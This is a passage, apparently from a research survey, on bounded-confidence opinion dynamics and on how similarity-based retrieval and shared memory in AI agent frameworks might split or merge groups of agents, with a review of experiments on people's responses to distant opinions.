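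xᵢ(t+1) = (average of all opinions within ε of xᵢ(t)) + ξᵢ(t+1)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. They proved that, for any starting opinions and any confidence bound, the agents' opinions eventually come within ε of one another and stay that close, a state they call quasi-consensus. The proof assumes that the random terms are independent across agents and rounds and never exceed ε/2 in either direction. It also assumes that there are fixed positive numbers a and p such that, in every round, each agent has at least probability p of being pushed up by a or more, and at least probability p of being pushed down by a or more.

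The first step is to show that quasi-consensus is permanent. Once all agents are within ε of one another, they all compute the same average. Adding random terms of at most ε/2 in size leaves them at most ε apart, so each agent still includes all the others in its average in the next round.

The second step is to show that all agents eventually come within ε of each other. In any round, there is some chance that every agent in the lower half of the range is pushed up and every agent in the upper half is pushed down. When this happens, the range shrinks by at least 2a. A long enough run of such rounds brings all agents within ε, and such a run must eventually occur because its probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

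That number can be extremely small. In one of their simulations, 20 agents with a bound of 0.2 formed three groups without noise, but merged into one when each received a random term between −0.02 and 0.02. With a = 0.01 and p = 1/4, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁹⁴ for each stretch of 41 rounds. The simulated agents merged far sooner than they would at that probability, because clusters can also merge in more likely ways. The theorem therefore shows that a split will end but gives no useful estimate of when.

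Su and his co-authors also show that the merged group keeps wandering over the whole scale and reaches both ends infinitely often. If the random terms can exceed ε/2 in both directions, and ε is at most 1/3, the agents never stay within ε of one another permanently.

Work on the DW model seems to contradict this. Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2009), in *Noisy continuous-opinion dynamics*, replaced a fraction m of the meetings with random jumps, in which one agent adopts an opinion drawn from anywhere on the scale. With 1,000 agents and m = 0.01, clusters persisted, with two large ones at a bound of 0.28 and one large and two small ones at 0.35. At 0.31 the population kept switching between these two patterns. Clusters disappeared only when m exceeded roughly ε/(ε + 0.87), or about 19% for a bound of 0.2. In the HK model, Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2013), in *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause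 model for opinion dynamics*, put the limit at about 51% for every bound and found similar switching between one and two large clusters near a bound of 0.242.

The results differ mainly because of how far an agent can jump. Under the conditions of Su and his co-authors, no random change can move an agent out of reach of a merged group. When agents can jump anywhere on the scale, some keep landing at distant positions, where they form new clusters or join existing ones. Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2010), in *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes*, found both behaviours in one model that limits each jump to a distance γ. With γ = 0.4, the clusters stayed roughly in place. With γ = 0.04 and a bound of 0.05, they wandered, collided and merged, and the researchers expect a single cluster to remain after a very long time. These jumps can exceed half the bound, but Pineda and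 his co-authors still count one cluster when a few agents lie outside it, whereas quasi-consensus requires every agent to be within ε of every other.

Large clusters drift slowly because the random jumps of their members mostly cancel out. Over a period in which each agent updates once on average, the centre of a cluster of N agents moves randomly, with variance mγ²/(3N). With m = 0.01 and γ = 0.04, a cluster of 100 agents typically takes about 47,000 such periods to move by 0.05, and a cluster of 1,000 takes ten times as long.

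For AI agents, slight variation between answers resembles the small jumps, while replacing an agent or clearing its memory may resemble the large ones. According to the 2009 paper, a large jump can also represent an agent's return to its own preferred opinion, if the agents' preferred opinions are scattered at random over the scale. The population's average opinion then tends toward the average of the preferred opinions, wherever it started.

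Noise also gives clusters a width. In *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2015) analysed a continuous-time version of HK and found that this width depends only on the noise level. As noise increased, clusters dissolved abruptly into disorder if the bound was small, but larger bounds produced no sharp transition.

### Mixing open and closed agents

If agents have different bounds, one may hear another that does not hear it, and a gap wider than some agents' bounds may close. Suppose three agents sit at 0.2 and three at 0.5, each with a bound of 0.15. A seventh agent, at 0.2, has a bound of 0.35. It hears everyone and moves to 0.329. The three agents at 0.2 still hear it and move toward it. After three rounds they are at 0.261 and the seventh agent is at 0.363, close enough for the upper group to hear it. All seven agree at 0.377 after six rounds.

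If the six closed agents have a bound of 0.1 instead, the open agent's first move, to 0.329, already takes it beyond their bound, so they don't follow it. It then approaches 0.35 while both groups stay where they are.

Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, found that a mixture of open and closed agents in large DW and HK populations can reach consensus even if both bounds are well below the value that a population with a single bound would need. The drawback is that clusters may drift a long way, because open agents can pull one group of closed agents toward another. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) reports that, in DW simulations where the closed agents had a bound of 0.1 or 0.2, agreement was greatest when the open agents had an intermediate bound. The resulting consensus could lie away from the centre of the scale.

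*When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020) reports that adding very open agents to an HK population whose confidence bounds vary at random can destroy consensus, because the open agents' opinions move outside the closed agents' bounds. Someone who wanted to reunite two groups of AI agents by adding a more receptive one would therefore have to keep its opinion within both groups' bounds.

### Radicals and fixed signals

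An agent with a bound of zero never moves but can still influence others. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014), Hegselmann placed a group of such "radicals" at 0.9 among 50 normal agents, who followed the HK rule. He varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the normal agents' bound from 0.01 to 0.5, and counted how many normal agents ended at the radical position. A single leader whose opinion counts several times has the same effect as several radicals.

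Adding radicals sometimes reduced the number of converts. For some confidence bounds, the number fell steadily as the group of radicals grew. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a slightly larger group converted everybody, and an even larger group converted fewer.

Adding radicals can reduce the number of followers they attract, as an example with two normal agents at 0.5 and 0.7 and a bound of 0.21 shows. With four radicals at 0.9, the agent at 0.7 moves to 0.8 and the agent at 0.5 moves to 0.6. They remain within the bound of each other, and both eventually approach 0.9. With five radicals, the upper agent moves to 0.814 while the lower one still moves to 0.6. The gap of 0.214 exceeds the bound, so the upper agent no longer influences the lower one, which stays at 0.6 permanently.

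Hegselmann also let agents average their bounds along with their opinions. Contact with radicals then made normal agents less open, and the radicals captured all of them only when the initial bounds were much wider. He cautions that each result came from a single run with evenly spaced starting opinions, so random ones might produce different patterns.

Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, found that when two stubborn groups with fixed opinions compete, a slight change in a parameter could switch all the normal agents from one group to the other. The most successful group was often medium-sized and held a moderately extreme position. Stubborn groups sometimes made the rest of the population more moderate.

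A fixed signal can also reach agents from beyond their confidence bound. In Zheng and Porter's model, one agent in ten, on average, hears a media source instead of another agent. The two sources are at opposite positions, and each agent is more likely to hear the nearer one. In their simulations, populations always ended in consensus or polarization, never in fragmentation. With the sources at 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome changed from two clusters to one at a bound of about 0.25. A large cluster could also drift toward one source, even though both were equally strong.

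### Common and different pulls

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, gave some agents a constant pull toward a fixed value h, which they call the truth. The rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢh + (1 − αᵢ) · (average of all opinions within ε of xᵢ(t))

The weight αᵢ is between 0 and 1. An agent with a positive weight is a truth-seeker, and one with a weight of zero follows the ordinary HK rule. The mathematics doesn't require h to be true, so h could also be a default stance that all agents share or a principle that an operator repeats to each of them.

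If every agent is a truth-seeker, all of them converge on h, however narrow their bounds. An average of opinions cannot be farther from h than the farthest agent is, so if every agent gives h a weight of at least α, the largest distance from h shrinks by at least a fraction α in each round. With α = 0.05, it halves within 14 rounds. Clusters cannot last because even agents that no longer influence each other are pulled toward h.

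Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, proved that even if only some agents seek the truth, all the truth-seekers still converge on h, provided that the weight each gives to h never falls below some positive minimum. Their proof allows agents to weight the opinions within their bound unequally, as long as these weights also stay above a positive minimum. The other agents may follow the truth-seekers or remain in separate clusters.

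Convergence can also be interrupted after it seems complete. Kurz and Rambau describe a case that can be illustrated with a bound of 0.2 and h = 0.2. One truth-seeker with α = 0.1 starts at 0.4, and an ordinary agent starts at 0.001. The truth-seeker approaches 0.2 from above and is within 0.001 of it after 51 rounds. The ordinary agent is then within its bound for the first time, and in the next round the truth-seeker drops to 0.111. It eventually returns to 0.2. Placing the ordinary agent closer to 0 can delay the interruption for any number of rounds, so there is no general limit on the convergence time that depends only on the number of agents, their bound and their weights.

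Hegselmann and Krause also proved that under certain conditions a single truth-seeker can lead everyone to the truth. But in a variant where agents have more restricted access to the truth, Glass and Glass found that raising the share of truth-seekers had little effect on convergence.

Pulls toward different targets have the opposite effect to a common pull. Suppose pulls of equal weight α draw the agents in one group toward h₁ and those in another toward h₂. If the groups are too far apart to hear each other, each settles at its own target, so the distance between them is |h₁ − h₂|. If all agents can hear one another, they all compute the same average and only the pulls separate them, so the distance is α|h₁ − h₂|.

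With targets 0.5 apart and α = 0.1, the groups end up 0.5 apart in the first case but only 0.05 apart in the second. With a bound of 0.2, either outcome can persist, and the starting positions determine which one occurs. Filtering can turn a slight difference in defaults into a wide and lasting division. If α|h₁ − h₂| is larger than ε, the groups cannot stay together. Even if a mediator brought them to the same point, the next update would separate them again.

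Pulls can also protect a split from a bridging agent. Suppose the six agents, in their two groups at 0.334 and 0.666, each have a pull back toward their group's position, and the seventh agent joins at 0.5 with no pull. With α = 0.2, the groups come within range of each other after three rounds and then stay only 0.066 apart. With α = 0.4, they never get closer than about 0.241, which exceeds their bound of 0.21, so the split survives.

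If two groups of AI agents run on language models with different default stances, those defaults may pull the groups toward different opinions, while a default shared by all agents would pull them toward the same one. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly language models return to their defaults.

### How an observer could tell

A lack of movement is weak evidence that clusters will last. The truth-seeker above seemed settled for dozens of rounds before it moved, and large clusters may drift too slowly to notice. An observer who can intervene learns more by adding a neutral agent between the groups, trying several positions in turn. If the groups move together and merge, only the lack of contact was keeping them apart. If they do not merge, the observer can remove the agent and watch what happens next. Groups with pulls of their own return to their old positions, while ordinary HK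 groups stay where the extra agent left them.

If the groups are more than 2ε apart, no agent with the same bound can hear both, so a failure to merge in this test is weak evidence of what a chain of several agents would do. A stronger test is to let all agents hear one another for a while and then restore the original filter. Groups that separate again have some source of difference besides the filter, such as different pulls. Groups that stay together may still have pulls, but ones too weak to divide them again on their own.

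An observer who cannot intervene can still track individual agents as well as clusters. If the clusters stay in place while agents keep moving between them, large random jumps are probably replenishing the clusters, which can outlast any particular member. If membership is steady but the cluster centres wander, and small clusters wander faster than large ones, small random changes are the more likely cause. Those clusters will probably merge if the population runs long enough.

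A gap between clusters is therefore enough to keep them separate permanently only in a closed population without noise. Under small random changes, they may stay separate for a long time, but not indefinitely. Clusters last longest when different influences draw them toward different opinions strongly enough to separate them again after every merger, and they last as long as those influences do.

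## Simulations and calculations of similarity-based retrieval and filtering

A filter can keep two groups apart only if it leaves them little or no contact. How much contact remains depends on how the filter uses similarity. Some retrieval systems return every item above a similarity threshold, some return a fixed number of the most similar items, and others only make similar items more likely to appear. These rules correspond to different models of opinion dynamics and can lead the same population to different outcomes.

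### Retrieval rules as opinion models

A similarity threshold acts as a confidence bound. Retrieval systems usually compare texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists of numbers that represent them, called embeddings, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both embeddings have length 1, the straight-line distance d between them follows from the cosine c:

d = √(2 − 2c)

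For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of at least 0.8 means a distance of at most √0.4, or about 0.63. An agent that moves to the average of all embeddings that meet this threshold follows the HK rule with a bound of 0.63, apart from a step that rescales the average to length 1. These embeddings can be up to 2 apart, so this bound is not comparable with bounds on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) proves that a recommender with a similarity threshold leads its users either to consensus or to separate clusters. In the version that measures similarity by distance, a threshold of s allows at most 1/(1 − s) + 1 clusters. The limit is three clusters for a threshold of 0.5 and six for a threshold of 0.8, so a stricter filter allows more clusters but doesn't necessarily produce them.

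A system that returns the k most similar items has no such bound, so an agent always hears k opinions. Ceragioli, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized solutions to opinion dynamics models with discontinuities*, call this rule "topological" and the threshold rule "metric". Influence is always mutual under a shared threshold, but under the k-nearest rule an isolated agent may hear members of a crowd that do not hear it. They show that the average opinion can therefore shift and that the population may not end in clean clusters, although opinions never leave their initial range.

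A graded rule excludes no agents but makes similar agents meet more often. The table compares the rules for 20 agents. Under the threshold and k-nearest rules, all agents update at the same time. Under the graded rule, agents meet in pairs and compromise however far apart they are.

| Rule | Ten at 0.3, ten at 0.7 | Ten at 0.49, ten at 0.51 | Nineteen at 0.3, one at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, ε = 0.2 | Stay apart | Agree after one round | The single agent stays alone |
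| k nearest, k = 5 | Stay apart | Stay apart | The single agent joins the rest |
| k nearest, k = 15 | Approach agreement | Approach agreement | The single agent joins the rest |
| Graded, no bound | Approach agreement, perhaps slowly | Approach agreement, perhaps slowly | Approach agreement, perhaps slowly |

The k-nearest rule can keep two groups separate even when they hardly differ, whereas a threshold of any reasonable width would merge them. It also draws a lone dissenter into a group, while a threshold would leave that agent isolated.

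### Hearing only the k nearest

In the first case in the table, each agent moves to the average of the k opinions nearest its own, including its own. With k = 5, the five opinions nearest an agent at 0.3 all come from its own group, so it doesn't move, and neither does any other agent. Tolerance makes no difference, because an agent that would move toward an opinion 0.4 away never receives one.

With k = 15, each agent hears all ten members of its own group and five of the other. The lower group moves to (10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7)/15 = 0.433, and the upper group moves to 0.567. The gap between them shrinks to a third of its size at every step, starting with a fall from 0.4 to 0.133. The groups stay apart at k = 10, when agents hear only their own group, but converge at k = 11, when each agent also hears one member of the other group.

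The same reasoning limits the number of lasting clusters. If every agent hears only opinions identical to its own, each must share its position with at least k − 1 others. Each cluster then has at least k members, so n agents can form at most n/k clusters, rounded down. Twenty agents with k = 5 can form at most four clusters. Rossi and Frasca (2018) derived this limit in *Asynchronous opinion dynamics on the k-nearest-neighbors graph* for agents that update one at a time in random order. They also proved that a population of fewer than 2k agents reaches consensus with probability 1.

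In their typical simulation with n = 20, k = 5 and random starting opinions, the agents formed two groups of ten, well short of the limit. A less common run left two pairs of agents between larger groups. They explain this with an example that has eleven agents at 0, two at 0.4, two at 0.6 and five at 1. An agent at 0.4 hears both agents at 0.4, both at 0.6 and one at 0, and these five opinions average exactly 0.4. An agent at 0.6 hears the same four middle agents and one at 1, which average 0.6, so the middle agents stay where they are. The agents at 0 and 1 have enough neighbours at their own positions that they never hear the middle agents, so they don't move either.

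Ceragioli, Frasca and Rossi (2020), in *Modeling limited attention in opinion dynamics by topological interactions*, proved that in a continuous-time version of the k-nearest rule, adding an agent never moves the members of an existing cluster. Under the HK rule, the two groups of three at 0.334 and 0.666 merged when a seventh agent joined at 0.5. Under the k-nearest rule with k = 3, a newcomer at 0.49 averages its position with those of two members of the lower group and moves to 0.386. It eventually joins that group, whose members stay where they are.

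Removing an agent can have a larger effect. If one member of the lower group leaves, the remaining two need a third opinion, and the nearest is at 0.666. They then move a third of the way toward the upper group each round until the two groups agree. By contrast, a cluster with at least 2k members has enough to form two clusters, and the 2020 paper shows that a suitable small disturbance can split it.

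These results are based on counts of agents, but an AI agent's memory usually holds notes. An agent that has written k notes on a topic may retrieve only its own, and can then form a cluster by itself. Memory stores also tend to grow while k stays fixed. With k = 5, a search returns a quarter of a store of 20 notes but only 0.025% of a store of 20,000. If the number of notes sets the limit, the maximum number of clusters rises from 4 to 4,000, unless there are fewer agents than that.

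### Random items and other changes to the filter

Random sampling can undo the isolation. In *Opinion Dynamics with Topological Gossiping* (Rossi and Frasca, 2020), each updating agent draws m of the n agents at random and averages the k opinions closest to its own among those m. The population always reaches consensus if n > 2(m − k).

The condition follows from a counting argument. Two groups stay apart permanently only if every possible draw gives each agent at least k opinions from its own group. In the worst case, the draw includes everyone in the other group, so it can contain k opinions from the agent's own group only if the other group has at most m − k members. This limit applies to both groups, so together they can have at most 2(m − k) members.

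For two groups of ten with k = 5, drawing 15 or more agents always yields at least five from the agent's own group, so the groups never make contact. With 14, contact occurs in about one update in 185, and with 10, in about one in three. Consensus is certain eventually in both cases, but with 14 it may take very long, because a rare contact moves one agent only a fifth of the way across and its next updates usually draw it back. This fits Rossi and Frasca's report of clusters that last a long time before agreement is reached. An engineer could apply this by ranking a random part of a store instead of all of it.

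Randomly varying the number of items users see is not enough. Lee (2024), in *Is Polarization an Inevitable Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?*, simulated users who started in a single bell-shaped group. In each round, every user saw the nearest 5% to 50% of the available content, with the share chosen at random, and then moved part of the way toward the median of what they saw, with some random noise. A minority of users produced the content at their own positions, and each item faded within about ten rounds.

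Users still separated into clusters. Changing the noise, the population size or the rate of production affected how fast and how strongly they clustered, but did not stop them from tending to do so. Lee leaves a full proof of convergence to a finite number of clusters to later work, so the result rests on simulations. Because only some users produce content, gaps in the supply may contribute to the clusters.

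Clustering also depends on the point from which the search starts. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who influence one another through a social network and read content creators, who adapt to their audiences. The recommender selects the k creators closest to a reference point, and the user reads one of them. Creators formed clusters when the recommender only maximized the match with each user's own opinion. When the reference point included the opinions of people further away in the user's social network, clustering fell, but the content matched users' own opinions less well. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a query that reflects the views of several agents instead of one.

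In *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, Blex and Yasseri (2020) model agents that belong to one of two fixed types and prefer links to their own type. They argue that the network splits completely even if an algorithm redirects links toward the other type. This conclusion is more pessimistic than Rossi and Frasca's but compatible with it, because agents in this model never change type, so contact cannot make them more alike. The argument also has a gap, because an agent's chance of choosing a similar partner rises with its share of dissimilar links. That chance should fall again once those links disappear, which is hard to reconcile with a complete split.

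### Favouring similar agents without excluding others

Sîrbu and colleagues studied the graded rule in combination with a confidence bound. Their simulation picks an agent i at random and then picks its partner j with a probability that falls with the distance dᵢⱼ between their opinions:

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σ dᵢₖ^(−γ), summed over every agent k other than i

The two agents then follow the DW rule with μ = 0.5. The parameter γ sets the strength of the filter. If an agent has three possible partners, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, then with γ = 0 it meets each a third of the time, as in the original model. With γ = 1 the chances are 57%, 29% and 14%, and with γ = 2 they are 76%, 19% and 5%.

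The main simulations used 500 agents with evenly distributed random opinions and averaged 85 runs for each setting. At a confidence bound of ε = 0.32, the original model gives one cluster. With the filter, a second cluster began to appear in some runs before the filter strength γ reached 1, and by γ = 1.6 the average effective number of clusters was very close to two. At ε = 0.35, the shift from one cluster toward two began at about γ = 1.3. At ε = 0.2, where the original model already gives two clusters, stronger filtering pushed the number toward three.

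The order of meetings probably explains this. Under random meetings, an agent near 0.5 compromises with agents on both sides and helps draw them together. Under the filter, it mostly meets its closest neighbours and soon joins a tight local group. If the middle of the scale empties before the outer groups have moved towards it, the gap between them can exceed ε, which makes it permanent.

The permanent split requires the confidence bound. At ε = 1, where every meeting leads to a compromise, the population always ended in one cluster, but only after many clusters had coexisted for a long time. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed to settle grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). By that formula, settling takes 2.7 times as long at γ = 1 as without the filter, and about 140 times as long at γ = 1.6. The number of meetings that changed opinions grew almost as fast, so meetings that changed nobody's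 opinion do not explain the delay.

Sîrbu and her co-authors compared populations of 100 to 1,000 agents at bounds of 0.3 and 0.32 and found that smaller populations split into more clusters near the transition. They suggest that this is because fewer agents cover the opinion scale more thinly at the start. In another test, they removed opinions around 0.5 from the starting population. This gap and the filter reinforced each other, so agreement required a wider bound than with either alone.

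Similarity may not be the only cause of slower settling and more clusters. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Node-Activity Levels* (2022) also found both, compared with the original DW model, when agents had unequal chances of taking part in meetings regardless of their opinions. A test of similarity filtering therefore needs a comparison in which some agents are just as overactive as they are under filtering but meet others without regard to opinion.

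Restricting who can meet whom makes little difference when the filter is weak. Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (*From mean-field to complex topologies*, 2022) ran the model with 250 agents on a complete network, a random network with about 25 links per agent, and a network with about 10 links per agent and a few highly connected hubs. Up to γ = 1.4, the results were similar on all three. Under stronger filtering, the simulations ended with tens of clusters, with more on the sparser networks.

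Many of these clusters might have merged later, because Pansanella and her co-authors stopped each run after 100,000 iterations, compared with 10 million in the original study, and some runs had not settled. The many clusters lay close together, since the average distance between two agents' opinions never exceeded about 0.17, roughly half the starting average for random opinions. On networks with four built-in communities, strong filtering produced fewer clusters than on other networks if opinions were randomly spread. But if the communities' opinions started further apart than the confidence bound, four or five clusters always remained.

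The extreme delays also depend on how the model handles nearly identical opinions. Since d^(−γ) becomes infinite at zero distance, Sîrbu and her co-authors treat any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. With two tight clusters of 250 agents, 0.3 apart, about one meeting in 3,000 is between the clusters when γ = 1, and about one in 364,000 when γ = 1.6. Raising the minimum distance to 0.01 makes it about one in 230 for γ = 1.6. Two agents that share a position rarely write identical notes, so a filter that compares texts may leave far more contact between clusters than the original simulations did.

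*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler curve, exp(−γd), which never exceeds 1. It applies this curve to selective influence, the weight that language-model agents give to messages they are equally likely to see. If the same curve governed selection, more than a third of meetings would still be between the two clusters at γ = 2. The shape of a graded rule can therefore matter as much as its strength, so we can't predict long delays just from knowing that a system favours similar items.

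### Similar text and similar values

All these simulations measure similarity between opinions, but retrieval systems measure it between texts. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested how closely the two correspond. In one example, the original statement says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A second statement reverses both claims in almost the same words, and a third agrees with the original in different words. A standard embedding model gave the reversed statement a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original and the agreeing one only 0.82.

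A similarity threshold of 0.8 would admit both statements, while a threshold of 0.85 would admit only the opposing view. Tightening a similarity filter can therefore remove agreement, whereas a confidence bound removes disagreement.

To see how common this is, Blair and his co-authors had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rewrite real participants' statements into 875 such sets of three. Four widely used embedding models ranked the agreeing statement above the reversed one in 48.3%, 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers designed the sets to mislead the models, so the results show what happens when wording and stance conflict, not how often they do in practice.

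The problem is less severe in ordinary text. In 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants, the same models were right in 58% to 65% of comparisons, meaning that they placed the statement a participant preferred closer to that participant's own text than a statement the participant liked less. People also approved of the most similar fifth of statements about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Text similarity is some evidence of shared values, partly because people who agree often use the same words.

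Such a weak connection would still leave a lot of contact between groups. In the earlier example, ten agents start at 0.3 and ten at 0.7. If 60% of what each agent retrieves comes from its own group, and agents move to the average of what they retrieve, the lower group moves to 0.46 and the upper group to 0.54, so the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.08 in one round. Even if 95% of the retrieved notes come from the agent's own group, the gap shrinks by a tenth per round and halves within seven rounds. These percentages are assumptions, not estimates from the deliberation data, which measure how well a model ranks pairs of statements.

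But text similarity could also divide agents that hold the same values. Two groups that write in different styles, or about different kinds of task, might rarely retrieve each other's notes, and their values could then drift apart unnoticed.

Developers can also make embeddings more sensitive to values. Blair and his co-authors trained the best of the four models on artificial examples in which wording and stance conflict, which raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on the misleading sets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on ordinary text. When they had votes on a topic, they could instead learn which directions in the original embedding matter for that topic. This method reached 77.6% on ordinary text, and about 50 labelled comparisons were enough to beat the general method. Such embeddings would help a platform show people a range of views, but a retrieval system using them to find the nearest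 notes would act more like the filters in the simulations.

Experimenters who use embeddings to measure opinions face the same difficulty. Probine and colleagues score each message by its similarity to one text in favour of a position and one against it, using an encoder designed to recognise stance. Blair and colleagues found that a stance-aware encoder ordered only 58.5% of ordinary comparisons correctly, fewer than the best general-purpose encoder. Their task differs from scoring a message against two reference texts, but the result is a reason to check embedding-based clusters by asking the agents directly about their opinions.

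### How agent memories rank notes

Similarity is usually only one part of the ranking. CrewAI's *Memory*, the 2026 documentation of a framework for building teams of AI agents, gives this formula with its default weights:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × importance

Similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the query and the note. Recency starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. Importance is a number from 0 to 1 that a language model can assign when it saves the note. All agents in a team share one memory by default.

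Suppose one note is at a distance of 0.4 from the query and is 60 days old, while another is at a distance of 0.9 and was written today. Both have an importance of 0.5. The first scores 0.357 + 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.532, and the second scores 0.263 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.663. The newer note ranks higher although it is much less similar to the query.

A note's recency and importance are the same for every agent that searches the store, so they make the agents' reading lists more alike, while similarity makes the lists differ. A recent or important note can reach two groups that would otherwise each read only their own notes. However, a group that writes more often will have written more of the recent notes and may draw the others toward its position.

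Other systems combine the same factors differently. heartbit-core, a 2026 framework, uses a weighting scheme credited to a 2023 paper by Park and co-authors and adds a fourth term for memory strength. OpenSearch's *Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API* combines similarity of meaning with keyword matching. Keyword matching may further weaken the link with values, since opponents in a debate often use the same terms. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, also merges results from both kinds of search, then adjusts for recency and importance. According to its documentation, an optional recency setting multiplies a note's score by a factor that halves every 30 days, but exempts certain permanent files. A permanent file that states a principle could therefore keep influencing an agent long after the scores of ordinary notes have dropped.

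Removing repeated notes can also weaken the isolation that the k-nearest rule creates. OpenClaw offers a re-ranking step that favours variety over repeated content. CrewAI compares each new note with existing ones and, if their similarity exceeds 0.85, asks a language model whether to keep, update or delete the old note and whether to add the new one. In the example with ten agents at 0.3 and ten at 0.7, if each agent has written one note and the system merges each group's ten notes into one, the store holds two notes and a search with k = 5 returns both.

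Merging is also risky because notes with opposite stances can have very similar wording. CrewAI's documentation lists contradiction as a reason to delete an old note, so the language model that manages the store might erase one side of a disagreement. The apparent consensus in the store would then result from that deletion rather than from a change in the agents' views.

An operator can also divide a memory without using similarity. CrewAI lets an operator restrict an agent's searches to its own branch of the store, and agents restricted to separate branches cannot retrieve each other's notes, however similar the notes are. If such agents form clusters, an experimenter must rule out the access settings as a cause before attributing the clusters to similarity-based retrieval.

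## Experiments on how one listener responds to distant views

Bounded-confidence models assume that agents ignore views far from their own. Retrieval software determines what an agent reads, but not whether the agent then ignores distant views. To test the assumption, experimenters have to vary the distance between a message and the listener's opinion, then measure how much that opinion changes.

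### Weaker influence, no influence and movement away

A listener who barely responds to a distant view may be discounting it or ignoring it. Some theories in social psychology predict that the listener will even move away from it. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) uses one formula for several of these responses, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1:

shift = α · (1 − γd) · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the listener's opinion, xⱼ is the opinion in the message, and d is the distance between them. The number α measures how persuasive the message is, and γ sets how fast influence weakens with distance. If γ is 0, the listener always moves the same fraction of the way. If γ is above 1, the listener moves away from any view more than 1/γ away. The table compares three values of γ with a confidence bound, using α = 0.3 throughout. A negative number in the table means the listener moves away.

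| Distance | Constant fraction (γ = 0) | Weaker influence (γ = 1) | Movement away (γ = 2) | Confidence bound of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.048 | −0.144 | 0 |

At a distance of 0.5, a listener with a confidence bound and one that moves away from more distant views both stay put, so an experiment must test several large distances to tell them apart. The formula cannot represent a confidence bound, because it gives zero influence at only one distance. Whether distant views have less influence or none matters for lasting clusters because, as shown earlier, agents that give distant views less weight still end up agreeing if they update only by averaging.

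### Experiments with people

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested these possibilities on students at the University of Groningen. In their first experiment, 89 students gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on one of the issues, but nothing else about that person, and answered again. The students repeated this seven to nine times with new issues and new people, producing 617 observations.

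Students moved farther toward opinions that were more distant from their own. The fitted curve gives an average shift of about 2 points at a distance of 20 and about 17 points at a distance of 80. Takács and his co-authors found no significant evidence that influence weakened or reversed at large distances. Students who moved away had mostly seen opinions very close to their own. This may be partly an artefact, because a student who already agrees with someone can only move away, so random variation in answers would look like rejection.

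In the second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions with real partners in 850 interactions. In 470 of these, the researchers tried to make the partner less likeable. The student's screen showed whether the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed the student in a Prisoner's Dilemma game, or had sent an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 33% of students in this condition moved toward it, 58% did not move and 9% moved away. Without the manipulation, the figures were 35%, 58% and 7%. The manipulation therefore made little difference to opinion shifts, but it was mild. The average liking score fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, still on the positive side.

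Students were most likely to stay put when their partner's opinion was close to their own. In the closest quarter of distances, 75% did not move, compared with 51% at all other distances, and the share did not differ between middle and large distances. If a confidence bound explained why students stayed put, the share should have risen with distance. Average movement alone could not test this, because an average can hide a bound if some people ignore distant views while others move a long way toward them.

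The participants were students who could assume that their partners were students too, which may have made distant opinions easier to accept. *Polarization on Social Media* instead recruited politically interested Facebook users in the Netherlands in 2020. In one experiment, 199 people read short texts for or against government action on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals. They marked their opinions on a slider before and after reading. In another, 272 people read posts written by participants in the first experiment, saw each writer's party preference, and estimated where the writer stood between left and right.

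Readers again moved toward the opinions they read, and they moved more if they thought the writer was politically close to them. The evidence that they moved away from opinions was weak and limited to very large disagreements. In a simulation based on these estimates, showing people a wider range of opinions reduced polarization. The effect of the writer's perceived politics suggests that people may discount an opinion because of who wrote it, as well as how far it is from their own. If language models do the same, labelling a note with its author's group could affect its influence.

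*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that when people estimate quantities, they give more weight, on average, to others' estimates that are further from their own. This is the opposite of what a confidence bound predicts. A person who sees that everyone else gave a very different number may conclude that their own guess was poor, but a disagreement about values does not necessarily show that anyone has made a mistake.

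Simple averaging fits the evidence from outside the laboratory less well. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, laboratory experiments typically find that opinions move closer together, while observational studies of online networks find support for bounded confidence and for opinions moving apart. One possible reason is that people online choose much of what they read, so an observer may mistake a lack of contact for a lack of influence. Another is that party loyalties are stronger outside the laboratory. *Polarization on Social Media* cites studies in which the opinions of American partisans online moved apart after contact.

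### Which speakers language models accept

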